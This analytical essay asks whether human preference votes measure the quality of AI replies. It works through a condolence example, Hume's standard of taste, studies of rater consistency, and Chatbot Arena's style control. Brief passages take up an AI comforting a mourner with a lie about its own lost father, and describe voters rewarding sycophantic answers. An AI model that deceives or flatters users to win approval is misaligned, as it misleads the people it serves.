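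### When people are wrong about what comforts them

A stranger may vote for a reply that the woman herself would find hollow. She may expect a reply to comfort her and then find that it doesn't. Shoemaker thinks that such errors rule out the simplest response-dependent theory, on which funny things are whatever typically amuses people. Someone can sensibly insist that the comedian Carrot Top isn't funny, however many people laugh at him. And people defend a joke by talking about the joke itself rather than how many others laughed.

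The comparison with colour provides a reply. Pettit describes how people who want to use "red" for the same things compare their impressions and discount some when they conflict. They learn to ignore how a wall looks under a red lamp, for example. Shoemaker's examples for humour include people who are depressed or exhausted, or who have heard the joke too often. For condolences, we might discount the votes of raters who skimmed the replies or had already read forty others that afternoon. This uses some responses to correct others, so it doesn't require a standard of merit independent of people's reactions.

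The reply works less well when careful readers still disagree. One mourner may want to hear that her feelings are normal, while another wants somebody to ask about her father. Shoemaker accepts that the deepest disagreements about humour may have no resolution, and he doubts that anyone can specify the standard conditions for it. Comfort is probably best understood as comfort to a particular person, which makes the judgment of a hundred strangers a poor substitute for that of the woman who wrote the message.

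The construct view works worst for helpfulness. In Wu and Aji's study, one answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Well-informed readers would reject this advice, but it is bad because of the coffee's effects, not because of the readers' reaction. Similarly, a second comment below Inzlicht and Cameron's essay says that people enjoy potato chips every time, and that someone studying immediate reactions might conclude that chips can replace meals. Someone who holds the construct view can agree with this criticism. Tastiness depends on the eater's response and nutrition doesn't, so a taste test can be a good measure of tastiness without measuring nutrition.

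### When a lie wins the vote

Suppose the AI tells the woman that it lost its father too and still reaches for the phone to call him. She feels less alone and prefers this reply to any other she has received. If her reaction is the quality being measured, the lie made the reply better.

Some people would accept that conclusion for comfort, since lies often are comforting and a tester can mark the reply down separately for dishonesty. Similarly, Inzlicht and colleagues call it "dishonest and manipulative" to deploy empathic AI without telling users what it is, but they don't deny that the users feel cared for. The argument is less convincing for empathy. People who call a letter empathic usually mean that its writer understood something about them, and the lie gives the woman a false reason to believe the writer did.

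A stricter answer counts only the reactions people would still have if they knew the truth. This meets Yates's requirement, because "the reader knows who wrote it and which statements are false" describes the conditions without mentioning comfort. Participants in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study still chose the AI's replies more than half the time when they knew which ones the AI had written, so hidden authorship can't explain all of the AI's lead, at least among onlookers. But the labels didn't tell participants that a reply might follow a template, and knowing that could also change their minds. If the reader must know "everything that bears on whether the reply is really comforting", the definition becomes trivial again.

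Approval can also rise because the audience changes. Yates discusses an objection by Simon Blackburn: if everyone came to approve of cruelty to animals, cruelty wouldn't become good, and people would simply have become worse. The usual answer is to tie the quality to people's actual present responses, so that later changes in taste can't alter what is good. Inzlicht and colleagues raise a possibility that tests this answer. People who grow used to an AI's tireless sympathy may start to find their friends' more limited sympathy disappointing. If present responses fix the standard, a friend's letter will be as comforting as ever even if nobody takes comfort in it. That is a strange thing to say about comfort, though it sounds more reasonable about empathy. (Training a model to flatter its users raises a related problem, which researchers have studied by experiment.)

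### The vote and the quality

These objections apply most strongly to a strong version of the construct view, which holds that the result of a particular vote is the quality itself. If that were true, no vote could be mistaken. The quality of the replies in Ovsyannikova and colleagues' study would have depended on whether the labels were shown, and a synthetic voice would get worse whenever its rivals improved.

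On the weaker version, quality depends on how people would respond, and a vote samples those responses. De Mesel and Heyndels draw a similar distinction in *The Facts and Practices of Moral Responsibility*. Our practices fix what it takes to be a table, but calling a chair a table doesn't make it one. They argue that practices can likewise settle what counts as funny, although laughing at something doesn't make it funny. If they are right, mourners' reactions over many years could settle what counts as a comforting reply, but 60 votes could still pick the wrong one.

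In the weaker version, the quality depends on what share of people would choose the AI's reply, in the group and conditions that matter. For example, the group might be bereaved people, each reading a reply to their own message and knowing who sent it. A test estimates the share among the people who took part, under the conditions they read in. Recruiting more raters doesn't bring the test any closer to the group or conditions that matter.

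The weaker version therefore allows for confounds, meaning anything that changes the votes in the test but wouldn't change the responses that matter. The weaker version still differs from the confound view on whether everyone could be wrong at once. De Mesel and Heyndels take up the philosopher Patrick Todd's observation that it could hardly turn out that nothing we have ever laughed at was funny. It is similarly hard to imagine discovering that no condolence that ever comforted a mourner was comforting, although whole societies have been wrong about medicines.

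The weaker version leaves open who belongs in *G*. For works of art, David Hume proposed a small group of qualified judges. For a condolence, the obvious candidate is the recipient, but the hundred raters who produced the 60% were strangers reading messages addressed to someone else.

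## The case that approval counts only under certain conditions

On the conditional view, approval counts when the rater is attentive, informed, competent and stable in judgment, and may count for little or nothing otherwise. Before trusting the hundred strangers' votes, people who hold this view would want to know whether the strangers read both replies to the end, knew who had written them, could tell a reply to this woman from one that would suit any mourner, and would vote the same way next week.

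Some defenders treat a qualified rater's approval as evidence of a quality the reply has whether or not anyone approves of it, just as a good thermometer's reading is evidence of the temperature. Others think the approval of qualified raters itself makes a reply good, which is a form of response-dependence with demanding "normal conditions". Testers can often ignore this difference, because either way they have to check that the raters are qualified.

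The vote total doesn't show how many raters have a firm preference. Suppose all 100 raters have one, 60 for the AI's reply and 40 for the person's. Now suppose only 20 have any preference, all for the AI's reply, and the other 80 pick at random. About 40 of those 80 will pick the AI's reply, so the total is again about 60 and the Bradley-Terry formula gives about the same lead, 0.405. If the tester asked again a week later, all 100 raters in the first case would repeat their votes, but only about 60 in the second case would (the 20 with a preference and about half of the rest).

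### Hume's good judges

The classic account of qualified approval is Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757). Hume accepts much of the proverbial view that there is no disputing about tastes. On that view, beauty exists only in the reader's mind, so a thousand different reactions to a poem can all be right. But he points out that nobody takes this seriously when two writers differ greatly in quality. Ranking the minor poet John Ogilby with Milton, he says, is like claiming that a molehill is as high as Tenerife.

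Hume explains that reactions can go wrong without being false. A man with a fever doesn't trust his palate, and a reader who is agitated or distracted shouldn't trust a first impression of a poem. Hume asks for calm, attention and more than one reading. He warns that a florid kind of beauty "pleases at first" but soon loses its appeal. Most preference comparisons record a single reading, so they are poorly suited to detecting this change.

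He also lists five marks of a good judge: good sense, delicacy (noticing small things), practice, experience of comparing works, and freedom from prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of people who have all five. Freedom from prejudice includes judging a work as its intended audience would, as a foreigner must do with a speech written for Athenians. So a rater of the condolence would have to read it as someone whose father died last week would.

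Even good judges sometimes disagree, and Hume calls some of these differences blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and no standard can settle which preference is right. On the conditional view, the mourner who wants reassurance and the one who wants questions about her father may both be good judges. A tester who averages their votes loses the most useful part of the result, which is that they want different replies.

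### What people would want if they knew more

Some economists and philosophers have applied a similar idea to a person's own good. The economist John Harsanyi held that informed preferences are what matter in ethics. These are the preferences a person would have with all the relevant facts, after careful reasoning and in a suitable state of mind. The preferences people show in what they choose and say may differ, because people can choose in ignorance. He also thought that people want more than happiness, including things outside their own minds, such as other people's love and respect. The bereaved woman may therefore want somebody to understand her, and not only to feel understood. If so, her informed preference could depend on who wrote the reply, even if the text were the same.

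The philosopher Richard Brandt counted a desire as rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which a person repeatedly and vividly thinks through the relevant facts. The woman might learn that a model wrote the reply, and that the model opens thousands of other condolences in much the same way. If she still found the reply comforting after thinking this over, her approval would pass Brandt's test.

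Testers can't observe such a preference directly, because it belongs to a hypothetical version of the person. Labelling the replies, as Ovsyannikova and colleagues did, gives raters one relevant fact but doesn't make them think about it for long.

### Does the choice of conditions bring in a standard?

Hume himself raised the objection that we need a way to tell good critics from pretenders. If good critics are the people who like good books, the account is circular. Earlier commentators made this complaint, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* recounts, but more recent ones see a regress. Hume's five marks of a good critic don't include liking the best books, but somebody still has to judge whether a critic has delicate enough taste or has made the right comparisons.

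Hume replies that these are questions of fact, however hard to settle, and he illustrates delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong. A tester could check raters in a similar way by adding a line about the woman's late mother to one condolence. Raters who missed the line would fail, and the tester wouldn't have to decide which reply was better.

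In Hume's story, the key on a leather thong found in the wine barrel proves that the two tasters really did detect iron and leather, but not that those tastes make wine worse. To show that perceptive people also judge well, Hume relies on general agreement that some people's taste deserves more trust than others'. Such agreement is plausible for epic poetry, which readers have argued over for generations, but people haven't had that long to judge condolences written by AI.

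Brandt tried to avoid any value judgment about which facts matter by counting a fact as relevant if thinking about it would change the desire. But a fact can change a desire without improving it. If the woman thought vividly enough about how a factory prints sympathy cards, she might lose her taste for every card she had received, including the kind ones. Anyone who wants to exclude that fact has to give a reason, which will probably involve what makes a card good. Harsanyi also required more than information, since he excluded antisocial preferences such as malice from the social good however well informed they were.

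The best reply is to admit that the conditions contain a standard, but a standard for judging rather than a verdict on the replies. "Read both replies" favours neither the AI nor the person, and a rater who had skipped one would probably agree to discard the vote. This defence works well for attention and basic facts. It works less well for delicacy or "relevant" information, where two testers with different ideas of empathy would choose different judges. (Whether those judges should be professionals is a further dispute.)

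### Four things behind a vote

Researchers have recently tried to test such conditions in models' training data. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should check whether votes express preferences before combining them. They draw on decades of survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly random answers. Many apparently had no opinion and answered anyway. Psychologists later found that people often form a preference when asked for one, so describing the same odds as "90% survival" or "10% mortality" leads to different choices.

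Ghafouri and colleagues sort responses into four types. The examples below are scores out of 100. The scores are for chatbot replies, except in the second row, where people scored how harmful a request was.

| Behind the response | Main test | Example from one rater |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude: no preference | Show the same item again later | Scores of 10, 50 and 100 for the same reply to "Hello" |
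| Constructed preference: a judgment built from whatever stands out | Ask for the same thing in different words | Harm scores of 100 and 0 for two requests to override a reactor's safety systems |
| Measurement artifact: confusion, haste or a fault in the test | Reverse the order of the items; look for scores that make no sense | Scores of 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's message |
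| Genuine preference, which may still be unsettled | Check for stability on all these tests and for similar views on related items | Scores of 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

They recommend dropping non-attitudes, redesigning questions that produce constructed preferences, and fixing the test or screening raters when artifacts appear. Genuine preferences, including those that conflict, can then go into training.

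PRISM, a dataset of people's scores for chatbot replies, includes 44 cases in which someone scored the same reply at least 15 points apart. Of these, 25 were classed as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. This doesn't mean that most scores in the dataset are non-attitudes, because only inconsistent scores were classified.

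The sorting also depended on judgment. Non-attitudes and constructed preferences can both produce unstable scores, so the researchers asked whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content. They decided that nobody could have one about a greeting, so they classified all 18 cases with generic content as non-attitudes. But some people do find "How can I help you today?" grating. The other replies a rater has just seen might also affect the score, as happened with Cooper and Yamagishi's synthetic voices. The objection to Hume's critics applies here too, since the researchers had to decide which preferences make sense in order to call a response a non-attitude.

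### How often votes change

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides some direct evidence on whether people repeat their preference judgments. Participants chose between pairs of answers to queries they had previously sent to ChatGPT. Some of the answers drew on personal details about them. Ten participants returned after three days to judge the same pairs without seeing their earlier choices. They picked the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 74% when they had first called one answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

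If every vote were either firm or a coin toss, 68% agreement would mean that about 36% were firm, because 0.36 + 0.64/2 = 0.68. (The firm share would be higher if some raters called a tie the second time.) Ten people are far too few for a precise estimate, but they were judging answers to their own questions, so replacing the hundred strangers with the bereaved woman would not guarantee a stable vote. The strength ratings that developers usually discard also seem to contain useful information.

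People may not know why they voted as they did. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wenbin Wu (2026) had 50 people choose between pairs of AI replies and then explain their choices. In four trials per person, the explanation page secretly presented the rejected reply as the one they had chosen. Participants did not report 91% of these switches. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the switched reply, which described Lucifer as a planet, as specific and accurate.

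This is weaker evidence against real preferences than it looks, because the explanation page didn't show the two replies together, and people may forget an unfamiliar text or trust the screen's record of their choice. Some participants gave reasons that fitted their original choice, and 40% showed some awareness of the trick. The result casts more doubt on asking raters afterwards whether a compliment really made a condolence more empathic, since people who can sincerely defend a choice they never made may also invent the reasons they give on reflection.

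### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of requests and moved mean ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale. Both figures should be interpreted with some care, and they concern harm rather than empathy or style.

The ratings came from Li, Mire and colleagues (2026), in *PluriHarms*, who had 100 people score 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness. Each person scored each request once, so nobody could check whether they would repeat a score. Ghafouri and colleagues instead looked at how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme, such as self-harm:

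inconsistency = variance within the theme / expected variance of that rater's scores in random groups of the same size.

A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests. Raters in the more consistent half gave harm scores 13.19 points higher, on average, than those in the less consistent half. If a developer kept only the consistent half, the overall mean would rise by about 6.6 points, half the gap between the two groups.

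The researchers reached each verdict by repeatedly drawing five raters and taking a majority vote. Compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11.3%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half flipped 11. These add up to 28 (18.7%), so the published figure may combine both comparisons.

A more serious weakness is that the ratio can count good judgment as inconsistency. Li and colleagues deliberately chose requests ranging from harmless to plainly dangerous. A rater who sensibly gives a low score to a worried question about self-injury and a high score to a request for methods will have widely varying scores within that theme. A rater who gives 90 to anything that mentions self-injury will look consistent and also strict, which may explain part of the 13-point gap. The experiment shows that the choice of raters can change a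 fair number of verdicts when only five people vote, but not that the verdicts improved. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the effect of filtering on trained models is still unknown.

Their test of wording comes closer to supporting the conditional view. For three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two requests in a pair. However, one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent, and the raters may have disagreed with that judgment. In the reactor pair, they scored the request for steps to increase reactivity while "ignoring alarms" 15 points higher on average than the request for a plan to "maximize reactor power output", which perhaps sounds less like sabotage.

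### The consistent rater who answers another question

Suppose a rater takes "helpful" to mean "informative". When asked to pick the more helpful condolence message, the rater chooses the one that lists bereavement services and explains how long grief usually lasts. The rater makes the same choice a week later, and again when the replies swap places. Changing the question to "Which reply assists the reader more effectively?" makes no difference, because the rater thinks information is what assists people. The rater also prefers the more informative reply in every other pair.

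This rater passes every consistency test because the misreading never changes and each test compares the rater's answers only with each other. The preference is real, but it is about informativeness. Hume noticed the same problem among critics, who all praise elegance and condemn affectation but find, when they discuss a particular book, that they mean different things by those words.

Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, meaning that the same question measures different things in different people. If 40 of 100 raters took "helpful" to mean informative and 60 took it to mean comforting, a 60% win for the warmer reply would mostly show how they understood the question. Researchers need other methods to detect this. In differential item functioning analysis, they match people from different groups on their overall scores and check whether the groups still answer a particular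 question differently. They can also interview raters about how they interpreted the question.

### When raters share a mood

Conditions can also fail for many raters at once. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful work may change what paid raters prefer. Let *p* be the probability that a rater in an ordinary state prefers one reply. If strain adds *d* to that probability, and a fraction *f* of votes come from strained raters, the expected share of votes is

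*p* + *fd*.

With *p* = 0.50, *f* = 0.20 and *d* = 0.15, the share becomes 0.53. A reward model that fits these votes exactly will score one reply about 0.12 above the other, although ordinary raters have no preference between them. Like a shared taste for long answers, this shift doesn't average out over more votes.

Agreement between raters doesn't reveal the problem, because a shared mood skews their votes in the same direction and may even make them agree more. Checking the reward model against fresh votes from the same workforce won't help, because those votes will be skewed the same way. Shared conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's illustrations, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group. For estimating an average, they give only about as much information as 48 independent raters.

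They predict that strained raters will favour replies that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them without reservation and delay advice, much like the AI's condolence in the running example. This is a hypothesis, and its numbers are invented. The evidence of strain comes mainly from people who moderate or label harmful content, and nobody has shown that strain alters preference votes. A direct test would follow individual raters as they saw more distressing material, which requires records that companies keep private.

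Even if the prediction is right, it isn't obvious which raters to trust. Hume's feverish man is a bad judge of flavour because food is meant for healthy palates. But a condolence is meant for someone in distress, so a strained rater who longs for reassurance may be closer to the bereaved woman's point of view than a calm rater. Hume asks the judge both to be calm and to adopt the audience's point of view, and here those requirements may conflict.

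### Stable preferences for bad answers

Retesting the raters can't settle that conflict. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that consistency isn't sufficient for validity, by which they mean only that a response measures the preference it is supposed to measure. If someone reliably preferred the advice to drink ten cups of coffee a day for stress, the preference would be real, but the advice would still be bad.

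Instability isn't always a fault either. Hume recommended a second reading because some writing pleases at first but soon stops pleasing. If a rater loves the AI's smooth condolence on Monday and finds it hollow on Thursday, Thursday's vote may be the better one. Yet this rater would fail a repeat test that someone who loved the reply both times would pass, and a developer might discard both of the first rater's votes.

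## Whether style can be separated from quality statistically

Instead of discarding unreliable raters, a tester can keep every vote and adjust the scores so that a model gains nothing from habits such as writing long answers. Chatbot Arena introduced an adjustment of this kind, called style control, in August 2024. Someone still has to decide which features of an answer are style, since this can't be determined from the votes. The ranking with style control on is therefore not necessarily a ranking by substance.

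### How style control works

Chatbot Arena computes its Bradley-Terry scores with a logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. Here the outcome is whether the left-hand answer won, and the only inputs are the names of the two models:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = *r*_A − *r*_B.

In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the research group then running the site added four terms to this formula:

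ln(P / (1 − P)) = *r*_A − *r*_B + *g*₁*z*₁ + *g*₂*z*₂ + *g*₃*z*₃ + *g*₄*z*₄.

Each *z* is the difference between the two answers on one feature: length, headings, bold text or lists. LMSYS divides the difference by the total for both answers, so for length

*z* = (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B).

Length is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments that models process. The normalized difference between answers of 520 and 500 tokens is 20/1,020, or about 0.02, while for answers of 40 and 20 tokens it is 20/60, or about 0.33. This makes sense because few readers would notice 20 extra tokens in a long answer, but in the short pair one answer is twice as long as the other. LMSYS then rescales the features so that their effects are comparable.

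The computer estimates the model coefficients (the *r*'s) and the style coefficients (the *g*'s) together. The model coefficients predict how often one model would beat another if their answers matched on all four features. Each style coefficient gives the change in the log-odds of winning for each unit of difference in a feature, whichever models wrote the answers. LMSYS found that length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, followed by lists (0.031), headings (0.024) and bold text (0.019). If a unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer would win about 56% of the time against one from an equally strong model.

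A single pair of answers isn't enough to separate style from quality. If the AI's condolence is longer than the person's, there is no way to calculate whether voters preferred it for its length or for something else about the writing. The regression relies on thousands of pairs in which the same model sometimes writes the longer answer and sometimes the shorter. If the AI's reply were always longer by the same proportion, the votes couldn't be used to estimate how it would do at equal length.

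The coefficients also depend on which other variables the formula includes. When LMSYS left out length, the coefficient for lists was 0.111 instead of 0.031. Long answers tend to contain more lists, so the coefficient for lists had included some of the effect of length. The coefficient for length may in turn include the effect of something missing from the formula, such as how much of the question an answer covers.

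### How the rankings moved

LMSYS introduced style control to answer why GPT-4o mini, a small model, ranked so high and why Claude ranked so low "when anecdotal experience suggests otherwise". Before the adjustment, five models shared sixth place.

| Model | Rank before | Adjusted for length | Adjusted for formatting | Adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
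| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (experimental) | 6 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |

These models are long out of date, but the table shows how much a ranking can depend on four features that a program can count. The top model, a version of GPT-4o, stayed first throughout.

The new ranking matched the anecdotes better, which probably made it more convincing. But the anecdotes were also favourable reactions, perhaps from people who had used the models for longer. They may reflect better-informed approval than a quick vote does, but they aren't the independent measure of merit that the confound view requires.

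Scale AI, a data-labelling company, applies a similar method to votes it collects during ordinary chats. In its *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025), the left-hand answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens longer than the other and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length, formatting and loading time moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first to fourth and GPT-5 Chat from second to first, so Scale AI announced GPT-5 Chat as the winner.

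Loading time mattered because users tended to prefer the slower answer. Scale AI suggests that they took the wait as a sign of more careful thought. Some models are slower because they reason for longer before answering, so the delay may not be purely a confound, even though it isn't part of the text. When Scale AI adjusted for loading time alone, the reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 fell from second to seventh. If the extra reasoning improved its answers, part of that fall came from penalizing the improvement.

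### Tone and emojis

Chatbot Arena extended the method in April 2025. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* counted emojis and used a Gemini model to sort the tone of the answers into five categories, from very negative to very positive. Adjusting for both lowered the effusive Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick in the ranking and raised the plainer Claude 3.7.

Length still had the largest coefficient, at 0.238. A very positive tone had a coefficient of 0.029, a neutral one −0.026 and a negative one −0.043. The coefficient for emojis was −0.004, or practically zero. Surge AI had accused Arena's voters of rewarding length, bold type and emojis, and these figures support the charge for length, weakly for bold type and not for emojis. (The tone categories may have absorbed some of the emojis' effect, since an answer full of smiling faces will usually count as very positive.)

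In direct comparisons, very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. But very negative answers also beat merely negative ones 65% of the time. Arena attributes this to users who asked for mockery, with requests such as "Roast me". Those users wanted rudeness, so adjusting for tone would remove what made the answers good.

Tone can also be hard to separate from correctness. One of LMArena's examples of a negative tone is an answer to a puzzle about Sally, who has three brothers, each with two sisters. The answer scolds the user for mentioning that Sally is a girl, then says she has seven sisters, when she has one. A voter who rejected that answer might have disliked the scolding or noticed the mistake, and the regression has no term for mistakes.

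The problem is worse for a condolence. The instructions to Gemini define a positive tone as "Friendly, supportive, pleasant, slightly cheerful". A condolence shouldn't be cheerful, but it should be supportive. If a tester adjusted the hundred raters' votes for tone, the result would estimate which reply would win if both were equally supportive, not which reply gave the woman better support.

### What the remaining 54% means

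The AI's 60% win rate in the condolence example is a lead of 0.405 in log-odds. Suppose that a regression on many similar pairs puts the contribution of length at 0.25, close to LMSYS's coefficient for one unit. The remaining lead is 0.405 − 0.25 = 0.155, or a win rate of about 54%. The fitted formula then makes these predictions:

| Replies compared | Log-odds | AI's predicted win rate |
|---|---|---|
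| AI's reply longer by the usual amount | 0.405 | 60% |
| Both the same length | 0.155 | 54% |
| AI's reply shorter by the same amount | −0.095 | 48% |

Whether 54% is a better measure of the AI's merit than 60% depends on why length won votes.

Length might be a confound. Perhaps the AI used its extra words to repeat how sorry it was, and raters mistook the length for a sign of effort. If so, the 0.25 comes from the raters' mistake, and the AI's real lead is 0.155.

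Length might instead be a mediator. The AI may have responded both to the death and to the woman's habit of picking up the phone, while the person mentioned only the death. Covering both takes more words. If raters liked that coverage, the 0.25 measures part of what the AI did well, and its lead in merit is the full 0.405. JudgmentBench declined to call length a bias in legal documents because of the same possibility.

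It is also possible that length is a constituent, meaning that it is part of the merit itself. People often feel that three lines are too few for a friend whose father has just died, whatever the lines say, because taking the trouble to write more is part of being kind. On this account too, the AI's lead is 0.405. (Whether an AI takes any trouble is another matter.)

These explanations can all be partly true. Let *k* be the share of the length effect that reflects merit. Then

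lead in merit = 0.155 + 0.25*k*.

If length is purely a confound, *k* is 0 and the AI would win 54% of comparisons on merit. If length is purely a mediator or a constituent of quality, *k* is 1 and the AI would win 60%. If half the effect comes from better coverage and half from raters mistaking length for effort, *k* is 0.5 and the lead is 0.28, or a win rate of about 57%. *k* could be negative if long condolences please the strangers who rate them but tire mourners.

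The votes can't determine *k*, because the regression uses only who wrote each reply, how long it was and whether it won, and the confound, mediator and construct accounts can all produce the same records. Defenders of the confound view therefore need other grounds for a low *k*, as do defenders of the construct view for a high one. On the conditional view, *k* might depend on how attentive, well-informed readers respond to length.

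LMSYS describes the adjusted scores as more reflective of a model's "intrinsic ability", but concedes that "the definition of a confounder is to some extent up to our interpretation". It adds that the style coefficient may itself be wrong. A worked explanation can make the answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and because the formula has no term for the explanation, some of the improvement will show up as an effect of length. In the condolence example, the 0.25 could include votes that the AI won for noticing the phone.

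The French government runs a site much like Arena, with more than 250,000 votes, mostly on conversations in French. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*, warn that its voters may favour answers that are longer, more confident, chattier or fuller of emojis, even when the information is about as good. They call this bias "difficult to disentangle from genuine user preference". The warning is sensible, but it assumes that a taste for chatty answers isn't a genuine preference, and someone who holds the construct view would say that it often is. Termignon and colleagues come close to that view when they say that many such effects reflect how people judge rather than mistakes in voting.

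They also mention that some users may vote without reading both answers, and this behaviour is easier to discount. In that case, longer answers win votes from people who don't know what the extra words say, which would support a low *k*. A regression on the votes alone can't separate these users from careful readers who found the longer answer more useful.

### Comparing answers of the same length

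Researchers have also adjusted for length in tests judged by a model. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a fixed set of reference answers. Dubois and colleagues (2024) made a length-controlled version by fitting a regression with a term for length, then dropping that term when computing the win rate. The length term flattens out, so beyond a certain point extra length makes hardly any difference.

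Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, match lengths before the comparison instead. Their test, AdapAlpaca, has five sets of reference answers, the shortest under 200 words and the longest 800 to 1,000, and compares each answer with a reference in the same length range. To check the test, they gave GPT-4 different writing instructions and had people judge the answers as well.

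| Instruction to GPT-4 | People's votes, ordinary references | Length-controlled score | People's votes, references of similar length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 11% | 35% | 30% |
| Be detailed | 62% | 54% | 56% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 67% | 49% | 59% |

Length-controlled scores estimate what would happen if the answers were equally long, so they are supposed to differ from people's votes on the ordinary references. Hu and colleagues compare the two and conclude from the difference that length control is badly out of line with human preference. It is fairer to compare the scores with people's votes on references of similar length. The scores are then off by five points for the concise answers, two for the detailed ones and ten for the last group, which is much better but not excellent.

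Matching by length also has problems. The ranges are 200 words wide, so an answer of 30 words can be compared with one of 190. Each range also has different reference texts, and GPT-4 may write better at some lengths than others.

Hu and colleagues also tested length without new information, by pasting the same answer three times. With GPT-4 as the judge, the tripled answers won less than half the time against the originals, while answers made longer by added detail won more often. Hu and colleagues conclude that length wins mainly by adding information, which makes it a mediator, so it is odd that they still call length a bias and design a test to remove it. The tripled answers are also a weak test of padding, because any judge would notice the copying, whereas ordinary padding repeats a point in different words.

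### From correcting style to checking facts

Arena now seems to apply style control by default to its main ranking of text models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that in August 2025 it went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula for models that search the web, because style affected votes on their answers differently. That exception makes sense only if style control was already the default.

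In May 2026, Arena added two more terms for votes that it collects by inserting comparisons into ordinary chats. One corrects for an advantage to the left-hand answer, which can't be related to merit. The other corrects for an advantage to models from the same company as the model the user had been talking to. Arena calls both advantages biases, but a user might reasonably prefer an answer that continues the conversation in the same manner.

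Arena has also become less sure that style needs correcting. In July 2026, it introduced an optional ranking that combines votes with fact-checking. In the announcement, Arena says, "Rewarding style is not an incorrect thing to do", and explains that its deeper worry is that a stylish answer will hide errors. To look for those errors directly, automated search agents check the factual claims in a sample of answers, and the results count for 25% of the score. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) presents style control as an indirect way to address the same worry.

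For facts, this is a clear improvement because it measures accuracy, one part of quality, separately, so nobody has to guess how many of a long answer's votes came from readers who missed its mistakes. Arena found only a weak positive correlation between a model's factual accuracy and its popularity.

However, about a quarter of the sampled text comparisons contained no claim that the agents could check, and Arena leaves these out of the factual part of the score. Most condolences would fall into this group, because nobody can verify a sentence like "He sounds like a wonderful man" online. The available correction for condolences is therefore still style control, with *k* unknown.

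### Prolific's "taste board"

Prolific, a company that recruits research participants, tried to separate good answers from pleasing ones in a large study, *The State of HUMAINE*. Participants in the UK and US talked with two unnamed models about whatever mattered to them. They then compared the models on task performance, communication style, how smoothly the conversation went, and trust and ethics, and chose an overall winner. Through June 2026, the study included 23,707 people, 51 models and 50,769 votes with a clear winner.

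One factor accounted for 65% of the variance in the five ratings. Prolific interprets this as a halo effect, in which an overall impression influences judgments of separate qualities. If so, asking people to rate style and substance separately will not separate them very well, as Wu and Aji's experiment had already suggested. But good models may be good at several things, in which case the ratings would move together even if people judged each quality on its own. In about 17% of votes, at least one rating favoured the losing model, so participants didn't always copy their overall verdict.

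Prolific also tried to predict the winner from features of the conversations and never got much beyond 66% accuracy. It suspects that this is close to 65% because the halo sets the limit, but the similarity between the two percentages alone doesn't convince me.

The figures aren't on the same scale, because a coin toss would be 50% accurate, while five unrelated ratings would have no common factor.

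To find out which features voters favored, Prolific had a language model score the conversations for features such as substance (how far the answer achieved the user's goal), sycophancy and verbosity. It reports the results as odds ratios, where 1.28 means that an advantage of one standard deviation in a feature multiplies the odds of winning by 1.28. The last column below converts the adjusted ratios into win rates between otherwise equal answers.

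| Feature | Odds ratio, unadjusted | Odds ratio, adjusted for model strength | Win rate after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substance | 1.49 | 1.28 | 56% |
| Sycophancy | 1.33 | 1.12 | 53% |
| Verbosity | 0.94 | 0.96 | 49% |

By these scores, people rewarded substance most, flattery somewhat and verbosity not at all. Prolific also counted "taste wins", in which the more effective answer won without being longer or more flattering, and "cheap wins", in which a less effective but wordier or more flattering answer won. Taste wins were about 2.5 times as common, which is encouraging, but the two kinds together make up a minority of the votes. Prolific puts the gap between them at about ten percentage points in mid-2025 and six in 2026. With a ratio of 2.5, a ten-point gap means roughly 17% taste wins and 7% cheap wins, so about three-quarters of the votes were neither.

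The result for verbosity seems to contradict Arena and Scale AI, which both found that longer answers win. The studies used different raters, models and kinds of conversation. They may also have measured different things, because Arena and Scale AI counted tokens while Prolific used a model's scores. A judge may call an answer verbose only when it uses more words than it needs, so a long answer full of useful detail would not count as verbose. Prolific similarly reports that long answers win if they are complete and lose if they are empty.

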